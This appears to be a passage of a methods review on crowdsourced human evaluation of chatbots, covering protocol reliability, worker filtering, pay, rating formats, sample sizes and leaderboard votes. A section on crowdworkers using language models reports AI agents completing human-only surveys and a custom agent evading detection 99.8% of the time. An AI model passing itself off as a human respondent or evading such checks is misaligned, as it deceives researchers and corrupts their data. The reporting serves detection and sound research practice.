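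Most of the individual statements repeated well too, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. The exception was the statement that it was obvious the worker was talking to a chatbot, at 0.646. In the second run, the ten bots' scores on this statement covered a range about half as wide as their overall scores did, so chance could reorder them more easily. The instructions also tell workers from the start that they will be talking to chatbots, so some may have rated how mechanical the bot sounded, while others may have simply agreed with a fact they had just read.

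The published scores give a better idea than a correlation of how often a developer's decision would change if the study were repeated. Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten bots, 39 had the same order in both runs. The best bot was the same, but the eighth and tenth bots changed places. Ji and colleagues also tested every pair for a significant difference in each run. The conclusions matched in 82% of cases at the usual threshold of 0.05 and in 84% at a looser threshold of 0.1, so a team repeating the study would have reached a different conclusion for roughly one pair in six.

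The set topics made no noticeable difference to the ranking. The correlation of 0.984 is higher than the 0.969 between the two identical runs, but with only ten bots that difference is not meaningful.

Comparing each model with and without a persona is a harder test of the method, because the two versions often differ little. The version without a persona scored higher in four of the five pairs in the first run, all five in the second and four in the third. Ji and colleagues had expected personas to help. The opposite result in 13 of 15 comparisons is good evidence that the ratings can detect smaller differences than the one between a good bot and a very bad one.

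### Ten very different bots

The ten bots differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. In the first run, their average raw scores ranged from 29 to 52 out of 100, with six bots at 40 or above and four at 34 or below. Any method that separates these two groups will produce a fairly high correlation, even if it ranks the bots within each group badly.

The same six bots led in both runs. The correlation between the published overall scores drops from 0.97 for all the bots to about 0.82 for these six. It drops because their scores were closer together, not because workers judged the better bots less carefully. Chance moved the scores about as much in this group as in the full set.

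If V is the variance of the bots' real differences and E is the variance of the random error in one run, the expected correlation between two runs is V / (V + E). Estimated from the two sets of scores, V is about 0.074 for all ten bots and E is about 0.0025 (a typical error of 0.05 on the adjusted scale), which gives an expected correlation of 0.97. If a team compared ten versions of one chatbot, the real differences might be only as large as the error. V would then equal E, and the expected correlation would be 0.5 even with the same protocol and workers.

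The correlation of 0.969 is therefore specific to this method and these bots. Ten pairs of scores are also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.87 to 0.99. A team comparing bots of more similar quality can still use the protocol but needs more conversations. Each bot's score in the first run came from 101 to 114 conversations, and four times as many would halve the random error.

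The same effect appears with other kinds of text. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), workers compared answers that people and language models had written from retrieved documents. A small group of weak workers and a small group of answers that hardly differed both lowered agreement, and better screening can help only with the first problem.

### Honest raters who fail the test

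The filter removed 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. Some of them surely clicked through without reading. When two workers who failed the filter had rated the same set of bots, the correlation between their ratings could take almost any value, as it would with random answers. For pairs who passed, it was most often between 0.6 and 0.7.

But honest workers can also fail the filter. A worker who finds all six bots poor, as bots of that time often were, will give them all low ratings. Workers who get several of the four weakest bots have less of a difference to report than those who get the strongest ones. A worker might also sincerely enjoy the bad bot's nonsense and rate it as fun. The filter removes these workers along with the careless ones, so the final scores come only from workers who clearly separated nonsense from ordinary replies. Their ratings are a reasonable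 guide to which bot is better, but a less reasonable guide to how much an average user would notice the difference.

The workers who failed also don't appear to have rushed. They took slightly longer per chat than those who passed, 7.0 minutes against 6.5 in the first run, so a minimum time would not have been a good substitute for the filter in Ji and colleagues' study. In *QAScore* (2022), which used worker checks and a repeat run to rate automatically written questions, the workers who passed usually took longer.

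It is hard to say how much the filter contributed to the 0.969, because Ji and colleagues correlate the runs only for workers who passed. Adjusting for harsh and lenient workers mattered little, since the correlation is 0.959 without it. Filtering may matter more, but in *LC-Score* (2023), where Mechanical Turk workers compared how hard texts were to understand, removing the workers who agreed least with others did not raise reliability at any cut-off. That filter was more likely to discard valid opinions, though, because it removed workers for disagreeing with others, whereas Ji and colleagues only require workers to be consistent with themselves.

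Ji and colleagues also credit their quality control with solving ConvAI2's problem of very short chats. Workers who passed wrote a median of 63 words per conversation, compared with 28 in ConvAI2's live evaluation. But workers who failed wrote 48, so most of the improvement appeared even among the workers who were filtered out. The ten-message minimum is a more likely cause.

### Pay, chat length and consent

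Ji and colleagues paid each worker $0.99 for the six conversations, including workers whose ratings they later dropped. At 6.7 minutes per conversation, the task takes 40 minutes, so the pay was about $1.50 an hour. A run cost $250 at that rate. At $12 an hour, 250 workers would cost $2,000 ($8 each), before the platform's fees. Many teams could still afford this, but the method's original "low cost" depended on very low pay.

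Recent studies pay participants more. *Mind the Style* (2026) tested a direct and a friendly version of a chatbot, and *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) looked at how people and a chatbot change each other's opinions. Both recruited on Prolific, as did Petrova and colleagues for their comparison of 28 models.

| Study | Pay per hour | Chat | Reasons for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | About $1.50 | At least 10 messages, about 7 minutes | No significant difference between ordinary and bad bots |
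| Petrova and colleagues | £9 | At least 3 turns, about 15 minutes including ratings | Three warnings for low effort |
| *Mind the Style* | $12 | About 10 minutes for the whole study | Failed attention checks, statistical outliers |
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | $12 | At least 5 messages and 10 minutes | Very short messages, incomplete answers |

Petrova and colleagues used a small language model to check participants' messages during the chat. People who typed single words or repeatedly pasted the same text received a warning with advice on how to improve. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received the three warnings that led to removal. Warnings give careless workers a chance to improve during the study, which a filter applied afterwards cannot do. However, the model checks only the messages, so it cannot detect someone who chats enthusiastically and then rates at random.

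Rules about message length need to suit the task. *Beyond One-Way Influence* excluded people whose messages averaged fewer than 40 characters, which makes sense when participants are supposed to argue about an opinion. In small talk, the same rule would probably remove many good raters, since the median message from workers who passed Ji and colleagues' filter had 27 characters.

Recruitment criteria determine whose opinions the scores represent. *HAL* asked for people in the United States who were fluent in English, had finished high school and had made at least two earlier submissions on Prolific. *Mind the Style* was stricter, accepting only neurotypical native speakers of English without dyslexia or impaired vision. Its restrictions reduce variation between raters, but a developer can't tell from its scores how the excluded people would experience the bot.

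A team also has to decide how often one person may take part. In Ji and colleagues' first run, 249 workers held 1,525 conversations. The task consisted of six chats, so they would have held at most 1,494 if each had done it once, which means some people did it more than once. If a few workers supply many of the ratings, the number of ratings overstates the number of independent opinions. *LEGOEval* (2021), a toolkit for running such studies on Mechanical Turk, can limit the number of tasks per worker. A repeat run needs new workers to test whether the result depends on who took part, because returning workers can show only that the same people are consistent.

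*LEGOEval* can also check the length of the chat and the variation in a worker's ratings before it approves payment. This saves money, but a worker who finds two bots equally good may lose their pay for saying so. It seems fairer to pay for the work and decide separately whether to use the data, as Ji and colleagues did.

The toolkit's developers tested it by repeating part of an earlier comparison of Blender and Meena. In 114 judgements, workers preferred Blender for a long conversation 72% of the time, against 75% in the original study, and found it more human 68% of the time, against 65%. Chance could easily produce three-point differences in a sample of that size. Like Ji and colleagues' repeat, this one reproduced earlier results for bots that differed fairly widely in quality.

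Workers should know before the first chat what the team will record and whether it will publish the conversations. Participants in *Mind the Style* gave informed consent before they started, and a university ethics committee approved Ji and colleagues' protocol. Consent has become more important because researchers now log typing and mouse movements to check whether the answers come from a person.

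### Workers who use a language model

Workers can now use a language model to do their tasks. In a live evaluation, a worker could paste the bot's messages into another chatbot and paste the answers back. The developers would then have ratings of a conversation between two chatbots, recorded as a conversation with a person.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how common suspected language model use is in ordinary surveys. In the summer of 2025, they posted the same five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 participants on each. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied questions and pasted in long outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted it at the end. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All of the workers had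 approval rates above 98%, so the common practice of requiring a high approval rate offered little protection.

The second figure may partly reflect carelessness, since a worker who clicks at random will sometimes tick the box that admits to using a model. Nobody knows for certain which answers came from a model, but whether a model or a careless worker produced them hardly matters to a team that needs ratings. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were not independent people. Ji and colleagues collected all their ratings on that platform, before ChatGPT existed or was widely known, and repeating the collection there today could give very different results.

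Figures from other sources are lower for most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a person. At a thirteenth company, the share was around 16% of 400 responses. Bradley's *AI agent debate* describes a test with 5,200 participants on ten platforms, which found AI agents (programs that fill in a survey by themselves) in at most 1% of cases on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the first study, and Bradley is Prolific's chief executive, so both have an interest in low numbers. Still, both results are consistent with Xu and Malkin's conclusion that the choice of platform matters a lot.

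Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. This figure may be too high, because people who had met the problem may have been more willing to respond, or too low, because others may have missed it in their own data. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

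### Which checks catch them

Of the 44 researchers, 28 had relied on unusually fast completion as a warning sign. In Xu and Malkin's data, however, suspected users of language models tended to be slower, perhaps because copying questions back and forth takes time. Their median was about ten minutes, against six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Simple open questions worked better. Xu and Malkin asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most people wrote "round" or "circle", while 80% of the suspected answers described a sphere. Of the suspected answers, 41% had more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. When they asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other 153 people did. A single such answer can justify a closer look at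 the log, but it isn't proof, since some people do say "sphere".

Blocking copy and paste did not help much on Mechanical Turk. About 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and some seem to have disabled the blocking script. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI reduced the number suspected of using it from four (8%) to none, though this could be luck. The request adds one page to the survey, so there is little reason to leave it out.

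The request has more effect on some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude often completed the ordinary version but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed the human-only version in 7 of 30 attempts. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey, they nearly always said they were AI if asked. Whether an agent discloses this depends on the product and the user's instructions, and a custom-built agent need not do so. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time.

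Prolific sells its own checks for AI use. Its *Authenticity checks* reports that the check for AI-written text has a precision of 98.7% (the share of flagged answers that really are AI-written) and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The precision will be lower where AI use is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 people use AI and the check catches all of them, it will also flag about 6 of the other 990, so more than a third of the people flagged will not have used AI. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes a newer check for AI agents that made no mistakes in a test with 125 people and 125 runs by five agents. With only 125 people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

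Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys, which differ from chatbot rating tasks. Sliders leave no text to examine, so a worker who chats honestly but lets an agent do the rating would be hard to spot. But a ten-message chat gives researchers much more typing to check than a few survey answers do, and they can log every paste into the chat box if the consent form mentions it.

Ji and colleagues' bad bot catches people who don't notice nonsense, so it is unlikely to catch a language model, which can easily detect it. An agent that rated all six bots would probably pass more reliably than a tired human. The filter therefore needs a separate check on whether the rater is human, and both checks will sometimes remove the wrong people. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting the exclusion rules and analysing the data before and after filtering. If two bots swap ranks when the suspected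 workers are removed, the team needs new ratings before it can say which one is better.

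## Controlled experiments: do single scores, sliders or comparisons separate bots better?

Ji and colleagues ranked ten very different bots twice using sliders and got nearly the same order both times. They tested only one format, so we can't tell from their study whether another would have needed fewer workers or separated similar bots better. Answering that requires changing the format while keeping the bots the same. Several teams have done this, but they disagree about which format is best, partly because they measure success differently. Some calculate how closely raters agree, while others count how many pairs of bots differ significantly, and a format can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

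### Scoring replies against a reference

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had 160 Mechanical Turk workers judge the readability and coherence of three bots' replies in 50 Reddit conversations. Each of four groups of 40 workers used a different format. One group scored replies from 1 to 6. Two groups used magnitude estimation, giving each reply a number from 0 to 999 by comparing it with a reply written by a person. The human reply always counted as 100 in one of these groups, while a formula set its value in the other. The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst.

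The table shows intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when all the variation in scores comes from the replies and none from the raters. "Consistency" excludes differences in how high raters score overall, while "agreement" counts them as error.

| Format | Consistency (readability, coherence) | Agreement (readability, coherence) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert item, 1–6 | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.59, 0.77 | 33 min |
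| Fixed reference of 100 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.92 | 43 min |
| Calculated reference | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.81 | 43 min |
| Ranking | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 | 33 min |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are the most reliable and Likert items the least. The agreement figures may be unfair to Likert items because the researchers rescaled the magnitude estimates first, which probably removed differences between harsh and lenient raters. On consistency, Likert items did about as well as ranking, and only magnitude estimation with a fixed reference did clearly better.

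The fixed reference's advantage could still save money. The coefficients seem to measure the reliability of a whole group's average rating, since they nearly always fall when the researchers split a group. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that about 17 workers with the fixed reference would judge coherence as reliably as 40 with the Likert item, though each would need 30% more time.

However, the workers who used the fixed reference also scored readability and coherence very similarly (a Spearman correlation of 0.79, against 0.1 with the Likert item). Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the number 100 acted as an anchor. Raters may have agreed more because they based both scores on one general impression.

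The result is also only indirect evidence for sliders like those of Ji and colleagues, which have no reference reply, because Santhanam and Shaikh left continuous scales of that kind for later work. They used single replies from one corpus and did not test which format best separated the three bots.

### Comparing whole conversations

In ACUTE-Eval, a method from Facebook, people first chat with each bot. Other workers then read two chats side by side, one from each bot, and pick a speaker in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) notes that this second stage adds human work, but that a team can reuse each chat in several comparisons. However, a thousand comparisons of the same ten chats measure those chats much more precisely than they measure the bot.

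Li, Weston and Roller (*ACUTE-EVAL*, 2019) first tested 13 question wordings. Workers compared a chat between two people with a chat involving a weak, repetitive bot, and the researchers kept the wordings that produced the most agreement. When a single question asked which speaker was more interesting and which more boring, 86.7% of workers gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% when it asked only who was "more boring". But each wording had only about 20 answers, all about one hand-picked pair of chats, so differences of five or ten points between wordings could easily be due to chance.

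They then compared their method with Likert scores from earlier papers for the same bots. The table shows how many pairs of speakers, some of which include a human, differed significantly in how engaging workers judged them to be.

| Set of bots | Pairs | Likert scores | Comparing human–bot chats | Comparing self-chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia (talk about a topic) | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |
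| PersonaChat (small talk with a persona) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

On PersonaChat, Likert scores separated more pairs of bots than comparisons of human–bot chats did, although Li and colleagues describe comparisons as the more sensitive test. The Likert scores came from different workers at different times, so the format wasn't the only difference.

Self-chats separated all nine pairs, partly because the Hugging Face bot, the runner-up in the ConvAI2 competition, produced nonsense when it talked to itself. In self-chats it lost to every other bot, including one it had beaten 54% to 46% in chats with people. A sensitive test can therefore find a real difference that users would never notice.

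### Five methods on four related bots

Smith and colleagues collected new ratings for every format. Their main bot was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), set to write replies of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They compared it with three variants: the same bot without the minimum length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version trained on Reddit but not further trained on dialogue datasets.

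Workers used five methods. In the first, they chatted and chose between two bots' replies at every turn, and the chat continued from their choice. In the second and third, they compared two finished chats, either between a person and a bot or between a bot and a copy of itself. In the last two, they chatted with one bot, marked each reply as good or not, and scored the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. The table shows how often the main bot won. Each range covers three questions, about preference, human-likeness and interest.

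| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller bot | Against the Reddit-only bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies at every turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Two human–bot chats | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Two self-chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| One bot, every reply marked | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| One bot, score at the end | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

No single method was best at separating the bots in every comparison. Comparing whole chats worked best when the bots differed in reply length, probably because the difference is obvious when two chats are side by side. End-of-chat scores worked best when the bots differed in size, though by only a few points. Choosing between replies at every turn worked best for comparisons with the Reddit-only bot, whose replies often didn't fit the context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies stand out more to someone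 in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it later.

Single scores don't produce a winner, so Smith and colleagues turned them into win rates by resampling. They repeatedly drew a random rating for each bot and counted how often one bot's rating was higher than the other's. If Bot A scored 5, 4 and 4, and Bot B scored 5, 4 and 2, there are nine possible pairs. A wins four, B wins two and three are ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 5.5 out of 9, or 61%. Differences between harsh and lenient raters pull this win rate towards 50%, because the two scores in a pair usually come from different people, whereas in a side-by-side comparison the same person judges both bots.

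The first method's high figures come from its counting rule. Smith and colleagues ignored the opening turn and gave each conversation to the bot that won more of the remaining turns. On preference, the main bot won 82% of turns against the Reddit-only bot and 93% of conversations. A bot with an independent 82% chance of winning each turn would win a majority of five turns about 96% of the time, so the rise from 82% to 93% adds no information about the bots.

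A higher win rate in the table also indicates a better method only if the main bot really is better. That assumption is reasonable for the comparison with the Reddit-only bot, but doubtful when the bots differ in reply length, because a format that encourages workers to reward long replies would look "sensitive" even if users liked short ones just as much.

Comparisons also took more time. For one pair of bots and three questions, comparing chats took about 18 hours of work (six hours per question), while chatting with both bots and scoring them took about nine. Covering all six pairs of the four bots would take about 109 hours with comparisons but about 18 with single scores, because each bot's scores can be reused in every pair that includes it.

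### Changes from day to day and late replies

Smith and colleagues found that single-bot scores depended strongly on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online. They therefore collected scores for all four bots at the same time. In a comparison, having harsher raters on a given day affects both bots alike.

They also divided each set of ratings into chunks of 45 minutes' work and calculated a win rate for each chunk. The standard deviation between chunks was 14 to 16 percentage points for end-of-chat scores, 8 to 11 for choices between replies, and 6 to 9 for comparisons of self-chats. Smith and colleagues consider end-of-chat scores less attractive for this reason. But comparing chunks of one collection is a weaker test than repeating the whole study. Also, 45 minutes of work produces only about 12 end-of-chat scores per bot, so chance alone would move the win rate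 by roughly 12 points. Most of the extra variation therefore probably comes from having few scores per hour. When the researchers counted only the winner of each conversation, choices between replies varied at least as much as end-of-chat scores (13 to 24 points).

Smith and colleagues also used a regression to predict each end-of-chat score from the worker's marks for the six replies, and later replies generally had more weight. Workers may remember recent messages better, and later messages may also deserve more weight because repetition and contradictions show up there. Either way, fixing the length of the chats keeps the scores comparable.

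Judgements at every turn can show where in a chat two bots differ. The main bot won only 26% to 31% of first turns against a much smaller bot from the same family, apparently because it less often answered "Hi!" with a greeting. From the second turn on, the two were close, so a score at the end would have hidden where they differed.

### Marking what the bot does

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* also compared formats, including its own method, ABC-Eval, which marks each message with yes-or-no labels for behaviours such as contradictions, factual errors and ignoring the user. The study used 400 chats with four bots, each chat about 30 messages long. Professional annotators from Surge HQ judged the same chats with 16 behaviour labels, with 1–5 scores for each message, with 1–5 scores for the whole chat, and by comparing pairs of chats.

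Raters needed practice and small tasks to label behaviours reliably. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the first pilot, raters watched for four to nine behaviours at once, and alpha was only 0.18. In the second, they watched for one to four, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the rise came from better-educated raters, but alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50 among graduate raters alone. A third pilot, with trained undergraduates, reached 0.43. In the main study, most labels had higher agreement than most 1–5 scores and most comparisons.

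To test sensitivity, the researchers used 32 chats per bot, or 32 pairs of chats per pair of bots, and counted how many of the six pairs of bots differed significantly at the 0.05 level.

| Format | Pairs separated per item, average (range) | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 behaviour labels | 3.3 (0–6) | 25.6 min per chat |
| 8 scores for every message | 3.3 (1–5) | 19.9 min per chat |
| 8 scores for the whole chat | 2.3 (1–3) | 2.8 min per chat |
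| 8 comparisons of whole chats | 0.8 (0–2) | 4.4 min per pair |

On average, the behaviour labels were no more sensitive than scoring every message, but some labels did much better than the matching score. Marking wrong facts separated all six pairs of bots, while scoring each message for informativeness separated four. The label for insults and hateful language separated none, because the bots rarely wrote any. The label tests compare proportions of messages, and messages from the same chat tend to resemble each other, so some of these differences may look more certain than they are.

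Comparisons did worst here, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but sample size explains much of the difference. With 32 comparisons and no ties, a bot has to win at least 23 (72%) for a significant result, and similar bots rarely differ that much. Smith and colleagues averaged 324 comparisons per pair of bots for each question. Comparisons need large samples because each one records only which bot won, whereas a 1–5 score records how good the chat was.

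The methods also differ in how much working time each chat takes. Conducting a chat took about eight minutes. Marking it with a shortened set of labels took another 15, while scoring it as a whole took only three, so a team using whole-chat scores could collect and score about twice as many chats in the same time. The researchers recommend whole-chat scores as probably the most cost-effective choice for overall quality, and the labels for finding out what is wrong with a bot. Suitable raters can be hard to hire, since few of the Mechanical Turk workers they tried passed the training.

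### How many ratings a comparison needs

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues calculated the sample size in advance. For this calculation, a team chooses the smallest difference that matters, the risk of a false alarm it will accept (usually 5%) and the chance it wants of detecting a real difference, known as power (usually 80%). Many teams instead collect ratings until the result is significant or the money runs out. Stopping at the first significant result makes false findings more likely, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a random difference to appear significant.

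When workers must choose one of two replies, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The variance of a fair coin toss is 0.25, and d is the distance of the win rate from 50%. With d = 0.1, n is 196, the number that Liu, Lange and colleagues give.

They also tried letting workers select both replies, one or neither, and calculated that this format needed 667 turns. They describe the forced choice as needing only 30% of that sample, but the two sample sizes are for detecting different gaps. A 60% win rate in a forced choice puts the bots 20 points apart (60% to 40%). To detect a gap of 10 points (55% to 45%), d is 0.05 and n rises to 784, so the forced choice needs no fewer turns than the other format.

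Their results with four bots based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fit this reading. One bot beat a rival by 62% to 38% when workers had to choose a single reply. When workers could select both replies, they accepted that bot's replies 58% of the time and the rival's 46% to 48%, so forcing a choice roughly doubled the gap. The researchers repeated this comparison three times in each format, and the difference was significant every time.

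Single ratings did not rank the bots reliably in their study. When workers saw one reply at a time and marked whether it was appropriate, the smallest bot came first with 94%, although it had lost to its larger version in the comparisons. The researchers suspect that some workers ticked "appropriate" without reading, which is hard to detect when that answer is usually right. Each bot also had only 11 to 13 chats, so a few generous workers could have decided the order.

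That problem affects the sample sizes too, because the formula assumes that judgements are independent. The 199 turns in one of the forced-choice tests came from only 20 chats. If n judgements come from chats of m turns each, and judgements within a chat have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With ten turns per chat and a correlation of 0.1, 196 turns are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. Liu, Lange and colleagues found no sign that winning one turn helped a bot win the next, but ties clustered in certain workers' chats, so it is safer to plan for more chats than for longer ones.

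For whole-chat scores, each bot needs about 15.7 × s² / d² ratings, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the gap between the two means. With a standard deviation of 1 point, which is typical of a 1–5 scale, detecting a gap of 0.4 takes about 100 chats per bot, and detecting a gap of 0.2 takes almost 400. The rule of thumb that a gap should be twice its standard error gives about half as many chats, and a team that uses it will miss a real gap of the size it planned for about half the time.

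### One person, four bots

A study can also combine ratings and comparisons by having the same person try every bot. In *iEval* (Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu, 2022), a worker acted out an emotional situation, such as failing a maths test, and talked about it with each of four bots. The worker then dragged each bot into a bad, okay or good category, and two bots could share a category. Each worker did this once for a positive situation and once for a negative one, and the 240 tasks used every order of the bots equally often.

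BlenderBot ranked first and the smallest bot last in both happy and sad conversations. MEED, which asked many questions, ranked second in happy conversations but third in sad ones, behind a plainer bot with safer replies. Testing only cheerful small talk would not have revealed this change in ranking.

Svikhnushina and colleagues argue that their format avoids the differences between raters that affect Likert scores. That is plausible, since each person judges all the bots, but they didn't test it against another format with the same design. Workers still use a three-step scale of bad, okay and good, which they apply after seeing all the bots. A bot rated "good" next to three weak rivals might be only "okay" next to strong ones, so results from different sets of bots are hard to combine. The researchers also recommend no more than seven bots per person, because raters have to remember them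 all.

### An order without a level

A win rate of 60% shows which of two bots people prefer, but not how good either one is. Liu, Lange and colleagues recovered some of this information by making the choice optional, and workers rejected both replies in 3% to 9% of turns. Large voting platforms offer a similar option and have enough data to show how judgements of relative and absolute quality change over time.

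The best-known platform is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. A visitor writes a message, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another has an expected win rate of 64% against it. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the expected win rates unchanged.

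Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that had not changed during that time. Over the whole period, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, it rose by about 14 points in all, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People became stricter about what was good enough without changing their minds about which model was better.

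The trend also appeared when the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, and harder questions explained little of it. People probably got used to better models, but this is a guess because nobody recorded which other chatbots the voters had used. The voters were volunteers, and about 86% of the votes followed a single message and answer, so the exact numbers may not apply to paid workers who rate whole chats. The warning about comparing scores from different years still applies.

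Chen and colleagues corrected for the monthly drift by estimating it from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team that uses single scores can make a similar correction by including the same unchanged bot in every round of ratings.

Comparisons have their own biases. Raters tend to favour longer replies, though this may depend on the instructions. In *SocialArena* (2026), raters had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the longer reply won only 51% of the time. However, the median difference in length was just three tokens, so raters usually had little difference to react to. Liu, Lange and colleagues also found a position bias. Workers selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%, although the order was random. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring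 one bot, but the bias still adds noise.

The top of a ranking can be unstable even with more than a million votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which models lead, because the best models are so close in score. It also describes work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred fake votes out of 1.7 million were enough to change the top ranks.

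According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will, by chance, be about 8 points too high on average. Developers who test many versions of a bot with crowdworkers have the same problem, which they can solve by having the winner rated again in new chats.

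*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes mostly reflect how helpful an answer seems and do little to enforce factual correctness, honesty or safety. Seeing answers side by side doesn't help a rater who can't tell which of two confident answers is wrong.

### Choosing a format

| Question | Suitable format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar versions do people prefer? | Comparison of whole chats | Plan about 200 independent comparisons for a 60–40 split and 800 for 55–45; check reply length |
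| Which bot's replies fit the conversation better? | Choice between two replies at every turn | Count chats as well as turns |
| How do many bots rank overall? | One score per chat | Rate all the bots on the same days, with each worker trying several |
| Is the bot good enough, or better than last year's? | One score per chat, or a question about whether the bot is acceptable | Include an unchanged old bot each time |
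| What should the developers fix? | Yes-or-no labels for each message | Train the raters and give them few labels at once |

A team with many bots can rate them all individually, then compare only the best ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that the two formats work well together, because ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons but are inefficient at ordering close candidates. With ten bots, single scores could identify the best three. The team would then compare three pairs instead of 45, which leaves enough money for several hundred comparisons per pair.

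## Correlation studies: do the items measure different things?

A questionnaire with five items may give fewer than five distinct pieces of information about a bot. If workers who rate a bot high for fluency nearly always rate it high for empathy too, the empathy rating adds little information. Researchers test for this by correlating the items with each other.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found strong correlations among the five items they used on neural.chat. Quality correlated most strongly with relatedness, which they also call contingency, and highly with empathy. They conclude that fitting replies matter for a good conversation. The correlations could also arise because workers who enjoyed a chat rated it highly on every item.

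Their correlations seem to be based on single conversations, and the correlations between whole-bot averages are somewhat different. Across the 12 bots in their main results, average quality correlates at 0.82 with both fluency and empathy, 0.64 with relatedness and 0.58 with diversity. Fluency and diversity are almost unrelated (0.17), so at least those two items seem to measure different things. All of these figures are rough because there are only 12 bots.

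### A halo or a better bot?

The halo effect is the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence their answers about separate qualities. If Bot A makes Ana laugh, she may give it a 7 for grammar that she hardly noticed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on the effect by Thorndike from 1920 and follows the common advice to judge each criterion separately.

The rival explanation is that good bots are better at everything. A stronger language model usually writes better sentences and stays on topic more, so its scores would rise together even if every worker judged each item separately. Both explanations can be true, as *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) notes about scores for language learners' writing.

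A high correlation therefore can't prove that there is a halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, tries to remove the real part of the correlation by estimating the score each essay should get and correlating only the deviations from it. The result depended heavily on how those scores were estimated. For the same human raters, the remaining correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the estimates came from human scores alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when they also included scores from language models.

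It is safer to collect ratings in a way that separates the two explanations, for example by having two people rate the same transcripts. Suppose one person's fluency and empathy ratings correlate at 0.70. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.50 on the same item, but at only 0.20 when one rates fluency and the other empathy. Without a halo or general harshness, one person's two ratings should also correlate at about 0.20, so the rest of the 0.70 comes from the rater. Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 corrects for random error and gives an estimated correlation of 0.40 between the two qualities themselves.

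This design can't detect a halo effect that all raters share. If long replies impress everyone, ratings from different people will still rise together. Researchers can test for a shared halo by changing one quality and leaving the rest alone, for example by adding spelling mistakes to half of the transcripts. If empathy scores fall too, spelling is influencing the empathy item. That influence is not necessarily a halo effect, because some readers may sincerely find careless spelling less caring.

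### Asking about each quality in a separate task

*RankME* (2018) tested a third design, though not on chatbots. Three programs wrote short texts from structured data, and three crowdworkers rated each text on naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. On a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 when workers rated all three items together and −0.01 when each item was a separate task.

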